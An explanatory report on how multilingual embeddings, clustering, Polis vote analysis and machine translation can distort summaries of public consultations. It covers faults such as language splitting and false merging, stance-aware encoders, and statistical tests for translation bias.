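# How multilingual text embeddings shape summaries of public opinion

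## How comments in many languages are turned into one summary

The organisers of a public consultation ask people what they think about a decision or a problem, then report the answers. When participants write in several languages, organisers have to compare comments in, for example, Portuguese and French to count how many people hold a view. Software now does much of this work. A common method turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compares comments by the distance between their embeddings. The software treats nearby embeddings as similar opinions, groups them and summarises each group. Governments, civic platforms and AI developers use such software, and a fault in it can change who appears to agree with whom.

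*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, covers 50 cases from 22 countries. The most widespread uses were translation, chatbots that help participants, and "sense-making", the OECD's word for software that analyses and clusters large amounts of text. Most governments used the tools ad hoc or in pilots. The researchers found their cases by desk research, and the report's second chapter, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, warns against generalising from them. The survey therefore shows that such tools are used in many places, but provides little evidence of how common they are. It also treats translation and sense-making as separate applications, although a multilingual consultation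 such as the Conference on the Future of Europe, which took contributions in 24 languages, needs both. In such a consultation, an error in translation carries over into the analysis.

### From comments to clusters

Suppose that a city asks its residents about bus fares and receives 1,000 comments in English, French and Portuguese. The route from there to a report usually looks like this:

collect → translate, or not → embed → reduce dimensions → cluster → label → summarise

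After collecting the comments, the organisers can either machine-translate everything into one language, often English, or keep the originals and use a multilingual encoder, a model that represents texts in many languages in one shared space. Either way, the encoder converts each comment into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Another algorithm compresses each list to a handful of numbers, often two, which makes the comments easier to group and possible to draw as a map. A clustering algorithm then groups the embeddings without categories fixed in advance. A language model or a human analyst reads some comments from each cluster and gives it a name, such as "Cost of free travel". The summary combines these names with counts and quotations.

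Everything after the embedding step depends on what "nearby" means. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. A result of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

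A hypothetical encoder represents each text as a vector of two numbers. It places "Buses should be free" at (3, 4) and the Portuguese translation at (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A French comment about library hours, at (4, −3), has a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 to the English comment. "Buses should never be free", at (5, 12), has length 13. Its similarity to "Buses should be free" is (15 + 48) / 65, or about 0.97, slightly higher than that of the faithful translation. The example is invented, but the cosine formula allows such results. Whether an embedding reflects stance (whether a text supports or opposes a proposal, as distinct from its topic) depends on how developers trained the encoder.

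They train multilingual encoders largely on pairs of sentences, each pair a sentence and its translation. In contrastive training, a widespread method, the encoder processes a batch of such pairs at once. For each sentence xᵢ, training adjusts the encoder so that the true translation yᵢ scores higher than all the other translations yⱼ in the batch, by reducing the quantity

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s · cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ]

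where the sum runs over every translation in the batch, including the true one, and s is a scaling number. Say that s is 10 and the batch holds one rival. If the true translation scores 0.6 and the rival 0.5, the fraction is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. Once training has moved the true translation to 0.9 and the rival to 0.1, the loss is close to zero. Over millions of pairs this pulls translations together.

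Another method starts with an encoder that works well in English. Developers then train a multilingual encoder to put an English sentence and its translation at the point where the English encoder put the English sentence.

Contrastive training and copying an English encoder both reward placing translations close together, which a multilingual consultation needs, but neither does much to separate support from opposition. The non-matching sentences in a contrastive batch are mostly about other subjects, so the encoder can distinguish them by topic alone unless developers add similar sentences with different meanings, such as negations. Copying an English encoder also extends its pattern of similarity in English to every other language.

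The early code of Talk to the City, an open-source tool for analysing opinions, compressed embeddings with an algorithm called UMAP and clustered them with one called HDBSCAN. UMAP finds each embedding's nearest neighbours and looks for a flat layout that keeps them together. HDBSCAN turns each crowded region of that layout into a cluster and leaves isolated points unclustered. According to AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, a language model first extracts the main arguments from the responses, and the software then groups similar arguments into clusters and subclusters that users can explore as a map. One of the tool's early reports, on a Taiwanese consultation about generative AI, can be read in English or Mandarin.

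### Three faults

A multilingual pipeline can misreport opinion in three ways that matter throughout what follows.

**Language splitting** occurs when comments that express the same view are put in separate clusters because they were written in different languages. Suppose 200 residents complain in French that the buses are too slow, 200 make the same complaint in Portuguese, and 250 residents, in all three languages, ask for more parking. If the encoder leaves a strong language identity signal in its embeddings (the part of an embedding that reveals which language a text was written in), the bus complaints may form two clusters of 200. Parking then tops the list, although more people complained about the buses.

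**False merging** treats different views as one, including views that rest on a culturally specific concept. In an imaginary consultation on care for the elderly, English-speaking residents ask the city to support families who look after their parents. Some Mandarin-speaking residents appeal to *xiao*, the duty of children towards their parents, to argue that children should provide the care and the city should stay out of it. Putting both groups' comments in one cluster named "support for family care" would count the second group in favour of a policy it rejects.

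**Framing dominance** occurs when a summary describes all participants in the categories or wording of one language group. Suppose residents submit 700 comments in English debating what free buses would cost, and 100 in Portuguese saying that a person without a car has a right to reach work. A summary with the headings "worth the cost" and "not worth the cost" can correctly count every Portuguese comment under the first heading but omit the reason those residents gave.

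Each fault needs its own test because fixing one can cause another. Removing more of the differences between languages from the embeddings should reduce language splitting, but if some of those differences carry meaning, removing them would cause false merging.

### Grouping people by their votes

Polis, the best-known alternative, compares people instead of texts. Participants on this open-source platform submit statements of up to 140 characters and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, which appear one at a time. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) uses "sense-making" to mean the analysis of attitudes of this kind, while another literature uses the word for work on text.

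In *Polis*, the platform's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), describe how the software groups participants by their votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills in missing votes and leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions along which the voting records differ most, which become the axes of a map. Next, k-means clustering places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats these last two steps. Polis tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that best balances closeness within groups against distance between them.

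To describe the groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement. The estimate is (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes), counting only that group's votes. If 8 of 10 voters in group A agree and 2 of 10 in group B, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25. Members of A are three times as likely to agree, so the statement characterises A. To find common ground, Polis multiplies the groups' estimates, which gives 0.19 here. A statement with 7 of 10 in favour in both groups would score 0.44 and rank higher.

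The number of groups Polis reports should be read with some caution. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that 85 of the 114 with a reported group count had exactly two groups. Polis starts each calculation from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number matched in only 70 of 112 conversations. Polis also starts its search at two groups, so it looks for a division even where opinion is fairly uniform.

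None of this arithmetic uses the words of a statement. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes the consequence for a Dutch civic association, which gave up Polis after one trial because its leader could see no substantive connection between the statements that the platform presented as consensus. For a multilingual consultation, this looks like an advantage, because a French speaker and a Portuguese speaker who vote alike are put in the same place.

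But people vote on the wording they read, and translation can change it. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, offers the voting interface in several languages, but this alone doesn't translate the statements. An older setup guide for the Polis server describes an option that machine-translates statements into the language of the participant's browser. Suppose a translation of "free travel should be for residents only" uses a word for nationals instead of residents. Voters in the two languages would then be answering different questions, but the software would record their answers in the same column. If they disagreed, the map would show a division between language groups that the translation had created. According to Gelauff, the standard export file of votes contains the time, the voter, the statement and the vote, so a later analyst couldn't tell from those fields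 which version a voter had read.

Leaving statements untranslated can also make Polis show them to fewer people. Polis draws the next statement at random with unequal weights, and passes lower a statement's weight. In the formula that Gelauff gives, the weight includes the square of (1 − p) × a, where p is (passes + 1) / (votes + 2) and a is (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2). If the first five people to receive a Luxembourgish statement cannot read it and pass, (1 − p) × a is 1/49. If five people who can read it agree, it is 36/49. With everything else equal, the unread statement has a weight 1,296 times smaller, and few Luxembourgish speakers may ever receive it. This example is calculated from the formula, not observed. It does not apply before 2018, when Polis used equal weights, or between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug restored them.

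Other civic platforms also put machine translation between the writer and the reader. According to Consul Democracy's *User content translations*, once one user requests a translation, every later user of that platform can see it. Loomio's *Automatic translation of user content* (2025) describes a similar store of translations for a discussion tool. Reusing translations saves money, but it also means a single mistranslation can reach everyone who reads in that language.

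### Letting a language model do the sorting

Some recent tools don't use embeddings. AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) describes a version of Talk to the City that prompts a language model to extract claims from the responses, cluster them at two levels, merge duplicates and write the summaries. The person who commissions the report can edit the prompts, choose the number of clusters and suggest the main themes. The British government's Consult tool also uses a language model to find themes in consultation responses.

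A language model can take a "not" into account where cosine similarity might miss it, so this approach may well reduce some false merging. It does little by itself against framing dominance, because an organiser who suggests themes in English has chosen the categories before the model processes any comments in Portuguese. The approach also leaves an auditor with less to inspect. Anyone can measure the distances between embeddings, but with a language model the auditor has to change the input, for instance by translating some of the comments, and check whether they end up under the same theme.

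The published error rates for Talk to the City are not broken down by language, so they are little help in judging how well it handles multilingual comments. In a project based on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan, reviewers flagged 4.91% of 529 extracted claims as inaccurate, miscategorised or fit for removal. Across its reports up to May 2024, the institute found that up to 10% of the extracted opinions repeated others or were filed under the wrong topic. The default model at the time was GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

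### Two multilingual consultations

A citizens' assembly of 40 randomly selected residents began meeting in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second city, in March 2026 to discuss the city's future. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) describes the process as of June, when the assembly was still under way. The city sent 10,000 invitations in five languages. At each table, a phone ran Dembrane, an AI platform that transcribed the discussion in the table's language and analysed it. The members checked and corrected the analysis, which the platform could then translate for the other tables and the plenary. One facilitator who spoke no French used the English translations to follow the French-speaking tables.

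The organisers first mixed languages at the tables, but constant interpreting slowed people down and made some reluctant to speak, so after the first session they grouped the tables by language. That seems sensible for the conversation, but it makes the results harder to compare. If the French-speaking and Luxembourgish-speaking tables reach different conclusions, the difference may come from their opinions, the dynamics at each table or the translation of the two analyses. The members' check guards against errors in the analysis of their own discussion, but it does not cover translations the platform makes afterwards. DemocracyNext helped to design the assembly, so its favourable account is not independent. The case is evidence for AI transcription, synthesis and translation in a real assembly, but it does not test whether embeddings group opinions correctly.

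At a much larger scale, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asks the public how AI should develop and behave. *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, which the project runs with the discussion platform Remesh and the recruitment company Prolific. Participants respond to scenarios, and the project intends the results to inform model responses and AI policy. The project reports that its first pilot had 1,200 participants from 68 countries in eight languages. Its website shows a question in English with an answer in Arabic that calls on companies to stop implanting beliefs that serve their own interests.

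Agnew, the project's research director, writes that the project also uses the answers as "ground truth" to measure how well language models predict the views of particular populations. A fault in the handling of languages could therefore reach the benchmark, and a model that reproduced the fault would look accurate. Agnew reports that 36.3% of 1,023 respondents had ever felt that an AI was genuinely conscious or understood them. Answers varied more between cultures among respondents who had never felt this than among those who had, and Arabic-speaking regions rejected AI consciousness categorically while Southern European regions remained open to it. This may be a real and important difference of opinion. To be confident of that, an analyst would also need to know which word for "conscious" the Arabic-speaking respondents read, and whether it means the same as the Spanish or Italian word.

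## Deciding which differences between opinions must be kept

An Arabic speaker and a Spanish speaker whose words for "conscious" differ slightly may hold the same opinion or two different ones, depending on what the organisers want to find out. The same is true of two people who support free buses for different reasons. Someone has to define "similar" before anyone can judge whether a pipeline groups comments well. For instance, an auditor can't count how often different views were wrongly merged without a rule for when two views differ.

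### Four standards of similarity

Organisers could use at least four standards to judge whether two comments are alike. Two comments have the same topic if they are about the same subject, and the same stance if both support or both oppose a proposal. They have the same supporters if people who agree with one tend to agree with the other, which Polis measures with votes. They share an underlying concept if both rest on the same idea, such as a right or a duty.

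Imagine a city that is considering two proposals, free buses and a ban on cars in the centre. It receives four comments:

- A: "Buses should be free, because everyone has a right to get around."
- B: "Buses should not be free, because passengers should pay for what they use."
- C: "Ban cars from the centre, because pedestrians have a right to clean air."
- D: "Don't ban cars from the centre, because disabled people have a right to reach the shops."

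Residents then vote on the comments. People on the outskirts, who depend on both buses and cars, mostly agree with A and D. People in the centre, who walk to work and can afford the fare, mostly agree with B and C.

| Standard | Groups |
|---|---|
| Same topic | A and B; C and D |
| Same stance (for or against the proposal) | A and C; B and D |
| Same supporters | A and D; B and C |
| Same underlying concept (a right, or paying for what one uses) | A, C and D; B |

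Every pair of comments belongs in the same group under at least one standard and in different groups under another. For example, a pipeline that groups A with B is correct if the standard is topic, but has made a false merge if the standard is stance.

The right choice depends on the question. A council setting bus fares needs to group comments by topic and stance together, which leaves each of the four comments in its own group. Grouping by stance alone is rarely useful, because A and C share only their writers' support for something. The same-supporters standard would help a council find a package of measures that residents of the outskirts could accept, but it needs votes, since nothing in the wording of A and D suggests that the same people support them. Grouping by concept would help the council explain its decision in terms that residents recognise. It is probably the hardest of the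 four to apply across languages, because a translator who writes "right" for a weaker word can create a shared concept that wasn't in the original comments.

Software can sort comments correctly by topic and still omit the differences of opinion the council needs to see. *Classifying multilingual party manifestos* (2023) describes models that sort sentences from party programmes in many languages into eight topics. A promise to enlarge the army and a promise to shrink it would presumably get the same label. That suits a researcher studying what parties talk about, but it would be useless for counting support for a larger army.

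Stance can also be too coarse a distinction. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (Gurukar, Ajwani and colleagues, 2020) compares two supporters of Brexit. One expects economic loss but thinks a sharp fall in immigration is worth it, and the other expects prosperity and more immigrants. Both belong in a count of Brexit supporters, but a summary of what supporters want from Brexit should report their views separately, because no government could satisfy both on immigration.

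To measure such differences, Gurukar and colleagues list the subjects that each opinion mentions, score the feeling expressed about each one, and match the subjects across the two opinions. In the simplest version the distance is

distance = Σ |p − q| / (2 × number of matched subjects)

where p and q are the scores that the two opinions give to a matched subject. An opinion that blames video games for violence (−1) and one that praises computer games (+1) are at the maximum distance, |−1 − 1| / 2 = 1. The method depends on a dictionary of positive and negative words and on a list of English expressions, such as "not" and "rarely", that reverse them. Organisers would need equivalents in every language of the consultation.

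### Embeddings trained on preferences

Most encoders learn to place texts on the same topic close together. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) argue in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* that collective decisions need a different kind of closeness, which they call preferential similarity. It expresses the same-supporters standard as a distance, so the closer a statement is to what a person wrote, the more likely that person should be to agree with it.

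In one example, a participant wants something to be legal and wants religion kept out of politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion but leaves nearly all the words intact. The encoder sentence-T5-XL gives the reversed text a similarity of 0.87 to the original, compared with 0.82 for a paraphrase that preserves the participant's opinion.

To explain the error, Blair and colleagues split each embedding into two parts at right angles to each other. One part carries preferences and the other carries everything else, such as wording and style. Let a be the participant's own text, p a statement that the participant prefers, and n one that the participant likes less. For embeddings of length 1,

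cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δₛ + Δₜ

where Δₛ comes from the preference part and Δₜ from the rest. Cosine similarity ranks the two statements correctly when the sum is positive. Say that Δₛ is 0.10. If people who agree also write alike, Δₜ might be 0.05, and the sum is 0.15. If an opponent has borrowed the participant's wording, Δₜ might be −0.15, the sum is −0.05, and the opponent's statement ranks first. Halving the weight of Δₜ would give 0.10 − 0.075 = 0.025 and restore the right order.

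The paper's theorem generalises this by giving Δₜ a weight λ and measuring error as the average of log(1 + e^−(Δₛ + λΔₜ)). If, for any given preference parts, Δₜ in the training cases is zero or negative on average, and negative at least some of the time, then any λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower error than λ = 1, the weight that cosine similarity uses. The theorem covers a scoring formula with a separate weight for wording, so it doesn't guarantee that training an encoder on such cases will have the same effect. That would have to be tested.

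The experiments use 11 datasets with 1,462 participants. Three are surveys in which people wrote opinions on abortion or chatbots and then rated AI-written statements. Three come from Remesh, where people also vote on one another's comments, and five come from Polis. For each participant, the researchers took something the person had written and two statements the person had rated differently. They then checked whether the encoder placed the preferred statement closer to the person's own text, which would happen half the time by chance.

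On these real votes, ordinary encoders do somewhat better than guessing. In the Remesh and Polis data, participants approved of the fifth of statements that the encoders rated most similar to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than they approved of the least similar fifth. The researchers then had a language model rewrite participants' texts to make 875 harder cases. Each case had two rewrites, one that expressed the participant's opinion in new words and one that kept the words but reversed the opinion. In most cases, three of the four encoders rated the reversed opinion as more similar to the original text.

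To create new, similar cases for training, the team collected 2,000 political and social issues, had one language model write five opinions on each, and had another rewrite a sample of these opinions in the same two ways. Training on 750 cases took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers stopped early because an encoder trained for longer would start to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement.

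| Encoder | Real votes, before | Real votes, after | Reversed opinions, before | Reversed opinions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Tuning brings a large gain on reversed opinions but only a small one on real votes. With sentence-T5-XL, the tuned version did better for 51.6% of the participants in the test and worse for 31.2%. Four of the five Polis datasets have fewer than 20 participants each, so their individual scores mean little. A language model classified 913 of the remaining errors, attributing 61% to surface similarity and 20.5% to participants having written too little to show their preference. No encoder can fix the second kind of error, but organisers could reduce it by asking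 people to write one more sentence.

Blair and colleagues found that a simpler method works better where votes on the topic exist. They left the encoder unchanged and used the votes to learn which 20 directions in its embeddings best predicted agreement. Accuracy rose to 77.6% on real votes and 81.1% on reversed opinions. The embeddings therefore already contained much of the relevant information, but differences in wording had obscured it when they were compared by plain cosine similarity. With this method, the voters determine which differences count. If nearly all the votes came from English speakers, the chosen directions would be the ones that divide English speakers.

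The most relevant test for this report's question is a small one on clustering. The researchers grouped Remesh participants by the average embedding of their comments and measured how much more often people approved of comments from their own cluster than from others. The gap was 5.6 percentage points with the original encoder, 6.7 after tuning and 6.6 with the directions learned from votes. Only the improvement from tuning, about one point, was statistically clear. An organiser who switched to the tuned encoder should expect slightly more coherent groups but much the same overall picture of opinion.

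Blair and colleagues report no test in a language other than English. In a multilingual consultation, language acts much like wording, because two comments in French share vocabulary even when their writers disagree. Training that lowers the weight of wording might therefore also reduce splitting by language. Researchers could test this directly with cases that combine a French comment, a Portuguese comment that agrees with it and a French comment that opposes it. The quality of the rewriting would matter, especially in languages that the generating model writes less well. When Blair and colleagues deliberately swapped the right and wrong texts in 10% of the training cases, accuracy on reversed opinions fell only from 80.0% to 77.1%, but with 30% swapped it fell to 64.1%.

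### What stance training can damage

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, found a drawback to making embeddings more sensitive to stance. Each search query joins an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", to a claim, and the encoder has to find arguments that take the requested stance on that claim. If the collection holds ten suitable arguments, the researchers examine the first ten results. They count results on the right claim with the wrong stance, which are stance errors, and results with the requested stance on a different claim.

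They tested three models before and after contrastive training. The table gives stance errors on 71 claims held out from training. Its results on the wrong claim come from a separate set of 150 claims.

| Model | Stance error, before | Stance error, after | Right stance but wrong claim, before | Right stance but wrong claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 38.1% | 8.8% | 12.6% | 27.1% |
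| Instructor-XL | 45.9% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39.7% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 12.9% |

Training nearly eliminated Qwen3-Embedding-8B's stance errors but more than doubled the share of retrieved arguments that were about the wrong claim. The training examples probably caused this. Every wrong answer in them was about the right claim, so the models could find the right answer by stance, with little need to distinguish between subjects. Removing stance words from the queries one at a time barely changed the original models' similarity scores but changed the tuned models' scores considerably.

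Adding wrong answers about other claims to the training data helped, as did adding arguments that a language model had rewritten to reverse their stance. On a larger set of 750 claims, the two changes together reduced the share of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's results that were about the wrong claim from 11.7% to 7.8%. The results were worse for the other two models. Mixed training reduced Instructor-XL's topic errors but raised its stance errors from 17.5% to 31.4%. Adding a second model that reads the query and the argument together lowered the untuned Qwen model's stance error by only about one percentage point.

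In instructed retrieval, the query states a claim and the stance to look for, whereas clustering software compares comments with one another without being told which proposal matters. The 39.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how many comments the model would put in the wrong cluster, and the tuned model's 2% doesn't guarantee clean clusters. Part of the improvement may depend on words such as "refuting" in the instruction, which residents' comments don't contain. The published instructions are also all in English. The retrieval results are still a reason for a team that tunes an encoder for stance to check topics again afterwards.

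### Recognising stance in several languages

In most research on multilingual stance, a model labels each comment's stance on a proposal rather than comparing comments with one another. *X-stance* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2020) collects 67,000 comments in German, French and Italian from Smartvote, a Swiss website where election candidates answer policy questions. Two of these comments take opposite stances on a free trade agreement with the United States. A German-speaking candidate wrote that Switzerland should have one with its second most important trading partner, while a French-speaking candidate wrote that such agreements threaten the quality of Swiss products.

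The candidates had also answered each question with yes, rather yes, rather no or no, so the stance labels come from the writers themselves. Vamvas and Sennrich trained multilingual BERT, an early language model, on the German and French comments. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The model scored 76.8 in German, 76.6 in French and 70.2 in Italian, which was not in its training data for the task. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 59.3 in Italian.

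The scores are old and newer models should beat them, but the dataset is still a useful test because each comment is paired with the proposal it answers. It is an imperfect model of a public consultation because candidates probably write more clearly than most residents and the dataset has no neutral label. It also merges "rather yes" with "yes", so a pipeline could score perfectly and still treat reluctant and enthusiastic supporters alike.

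*DimStance* (Becker, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restores some of that detail. Native speakers rated texts in English, German, Chinese, Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili on two nine-point scales, from negative to positive and from calm to agitated. Mild approval and passionate support get different scores, though both would ordinarily be labelled "favour". The best model's typical error was 0.68 in Chinese and 1.86 in Swahili. This gap doesn't prove that the model understood Chinese far better, because the Chinese ratings cluster near the middle of the scale, where any guess near the middle is almost right, and the Swahili raters disagreed with one another the most. The sources also differ, since the German texts are by political parties and the Swahili ones are posts on X. Organisers could use the scales to preserve differences in intensity within each language, but they shouldn't read a difference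 in average intensity between languages as a difference between cultures.

Labelled data is scarce outside English, so researchers have tried several ways to train models with less of it. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection*, use eight to ten times fewer examples in the target language than in the source language. A large language model receives a comment with its correct stance and explains, from the wording, why that stance is right. A small multilingual model learns from these explanations and can then label comments that come without them. This method beat the others in their comparison. *Winning with Less for Low Resource Languages* (2025), which covers English and Persian, reports that adding synthetic arguments for and against raised cross-lingual F1 to 69.4%. A model that also learned from a small number of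 accurate Persian translations did better, with much less computation. A city with a small budget may gain more from paying a translator for a few dozen comments than from generating hundreds of synthetic ones.

A stance label needs a proposal, and residents often raise matters that nobody proposed. A shared space of political opinions would avoid this problem. Lerner, Cave and colleagues (2025), in *Comment mesurer les biais politiques des grands modèles de langue multilingues?*, set out a way to build one. They start from the weakness that Blair and colleagues measured: an ordinary encoder would probably place "Liberty is an essential part of democracy" closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Their model instead learns to predict three kinds of label:

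- the topic and stance of passages in 3,219 party programmes, in 40 languages
- the party of speakers in parliamentary debates, in 31 languages
- the newspaper that published an article

The model also learns to keep translations close together. In preliminary results, training on topic and stance alone left a moderate language bias, which training on translations as well could reduce.

The three kinds of label don't follow the same standard. The programme labels train a model on topic and stance. Party and newspaper labels are closer to the same-supporters standard, but they are rough because party members disagree and newspapers print opposing columns. They are also risky for multilingual use. Most parties use one language, so a model can narrow down the party by recognising the language, which is the signal that organisers of a consultation want to suppress. The proposal is promising,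 but Lerner and colleagues give no figures yet, and this evidence doesn't justify using it in a live consultation.

### Writing the list before the analysis

None of these encoders can tell organisers which differences matter. Organisers have to settle that in writing, before anyone has seen a cluster, because people who have seen the groups can easily find reasons to defend them. A page or two is enough:

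1. State the decision that the results will inform and the questions that the report must answer. "How many residents want free buses?" calls for topic and stance. "Why do they want them?" calls for concepts.
2. Write each proposal in every language of the consultation, and say how to count conditional support, such as "free, but only for residents".
3. Collect pairs of comments that must stay together and pairs that must stay apart. Include pairs in different languages.
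4. Ask speakers of each language to add pairs of their own. Don't remove a pair without the agreement of the group that proposed it.
5. Date the list, publish it in every language and record later changes with their reasons.

For the bus consultation, part of the list might look like this:

| Pair of comments | Rule |
|---|---|
| "Buses should be free" in English and in Portuguese | Same group |
| "Buses should be free" and "Buses should never be free" | Different groups |
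| "Free for everyone" and "Free for residents" | Different groups, because the costs differ |
| Free because travel is a right, and free because cars pollute | Same count, but the summary gives both reasons |

The fourth step lets each language group veto the removal of a distinction from the list. The officials who will use the results know which distinctions affect the decision, and the engineers know which ones the software can preserve, but neither can be expected to notice a distinction that exists only in a language they don't speak. With these vetoes, the list can grow until the summary is too long to read. Organisers can then keep a distinction in the data and leave it out of the headline figures, provided that they say so.

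*Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), an essay by Beth Simone Noveck for Reboot Democracy, sets standards for governments that use AI to listen to the public. Four of them are relevant to the list. The first is fidelity to what people said, which is a reason to build pairs from real comments, because organisers who invent examples tend to write them in their own terms. Plurality means preserving disagreement, so the size of a group shouldn't decide whether its distinction is kept. Traceability requires organisers to store each original comment with its language, any translation, and the rule that put it in its group. Contestability means the people represented can object. A Mandarin speaker who finds her appeal to *xiao* filed under "support for family care" could point to the pair that should have kept the two apart, or ask the organisers to add one.

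## Translating comments before they are compared

The first technical choice in a multilingual consultation is whether to translate the comments or embed the originals. Political scientists have often translated first. *Approaching Party Policy Diffusion*, for instance, uses machine translation to estimate how closely party manifestos from nineteen Western democracies resemble one another. Every step after translation runs in English, so a team can use any good English encoder, and an analyst who reads only English can check every cluster.

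Translating comments before embedding them introduces translation artefacts, features of a text that come from its having been translated, not from what its author meant. Embedding the originals avoids artefacts in the comments themselves, but the encoder has to work well in every language, and its embeddings may still reflect which language a comment was written in. An analyst who can't read Portuguese will also need translations to find out what a Portuguese cluster is about. Translators' choices can still affect the embeddings through the encoder's training data. If translators often dropped a hedge from the training sentences, the encoder learned to treat the hedged and unhedged versions as equivalent.

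### What a translation can change

The following comments are invented, but each translation is one that a hurried translator or a machine could produce.

| What changes | Original comment | Possible translation | Where the comment may end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | "Ces bus, c'est nul" (mild slang) | "These buses are crap" | Among angry comments, or in the filter for abuse |
| Politeness | "Seria possível pensar em autocarros gratuitos?" (a courteous request) | "Is it possible to think about free buses?" | Among questions about the scheme, not support for it |
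| Hedging | "La ville aurait supprimé la ligne 4" (the city has *reportedly* cut it) | "The city cut line 4" | Among complaints from people who have lost their bus |
| Ambiguity | "Je veux plus de bus" (more buses or, in casual writing, no more buses) | "I want more buses" | Among supporters, whatever the writer meant |
| A term without an equivalent | "Le bus est un service public" (which in France implies equal access) | "The bus is a public service" | Among remarks about who runs the buses |

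An ambiguous comment may be the hardest of these to catch later. A French analyst who read the original could mark it as unclear, but the English version is clear, so someone who reads only the translation has no reason to check the original. The last row is an example of what *From Words to Worlds* (2026) calls literalization, a word-for-word translation that loses the conventional or cultural sense. It is one of seven kinds of cultural error in the paper's classification. Such cultural errors persisted in systems whose sentences looked good overall.

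Some translation errors reverse the meaning of a comment. *XNLIeu* (2024) describes a Basque dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, for which professional translators corrected a machine translation from English. The machine translation had turned "No, I live off campus" into the Basque for "I don't live off campus". Other errors changed a tense or left out crucial information. Translation systems have improved a good deal since then, but an organiser still needs a way to find out whether such errors favour one side.

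Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, adapt two standard statistical tests for this purpose. McNemar's test considers only the texts whose stance changes in translation. Let b be the number that go from support to opposition and c the number that go the other way. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a city translates 1,000 comments, and 30 supporters turn into opponents while 10 opponents turn into supporters. The result is (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10, well above 3.84, the usual limit for what chance would explain. If 20 people change in each direction, the result is 0. The totals for and against are then correct, but the software has still recorded 40 people on the wrong side, and some of them will appear in the wrong cluster. The other test compares the proportion of supporters before and after translation.

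Shafiabadi and Yvon first checked that the tests could detect distortions they had introduced on purpose. They then evaluated twelve multilingual models and found none that reliably preserved stance in every language direction they tried. This standard is strict, since a model fails if it does badly in a single direction, so the result doesn't mean that most translated comments change sides. Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, compared three translation models in five languages and found shifts in sentiment, but none consistent enough to call a bias. However, a translation can preserve a comment's sentiment and still change its stance, for example if the comment stays just as angry but its target changes from the fare to the subsidy.

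### Testing whether similar texts stay similar

A translation error matters for clustering if it changes which comments are close together. *Linear Cross-Lingual Mapping of Sentence Embeddings* (Vasilyev, Isono and Bohannon, 2023) describes the ideal as translating two sentences without changing the similarity between their embeddings.

Boratyn and colleagues examined how well machine translation preserves the similarity between texts in *Is Textual Similarity Invariant under Machine Translation?*, which the newsletter Machine Translation Digest (2026) summarises. They translated more than 2,800 party manifestos in 28 languages into English with the European Union's eTranslation service and compared paragraphs by cosine similarity. Some change was inevitable, so they treated it as too large only if it exceeded the amount by which similarity scores for the original texts already differ between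 embedding models.

They then ran a non-inferiority test for each language. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. Here is the logic in outline, with invented figures for Portuguese and a simple measure of disagreement:

1. Embed the Portuguese paragraphs with two encoders. With each encoder, calculate the similarity of every pair of paragraphs. A thousand paragraphs give 499,500 pairs.
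2. Measure how far the encoders disagree. If their two lists of similarities have a correlation of 0.80, the disagreement is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. That becomes the threshold, because an analyst accepts about this much variation simply by picking one encoder and not the other.
3. Translate the paragraphs into English, embed the translations, and compare their similarities with those of the originals in the same way.
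4. Calculate a confidence interval for this second disagreement. If it runs from 0.11 to 0.15, all of it is below 0.20 and translation has preserved similarity. If it runs from 0.24 to 0.29, translation has distorted it. An interval from 0.17 to 0.23 leaves the matter open.

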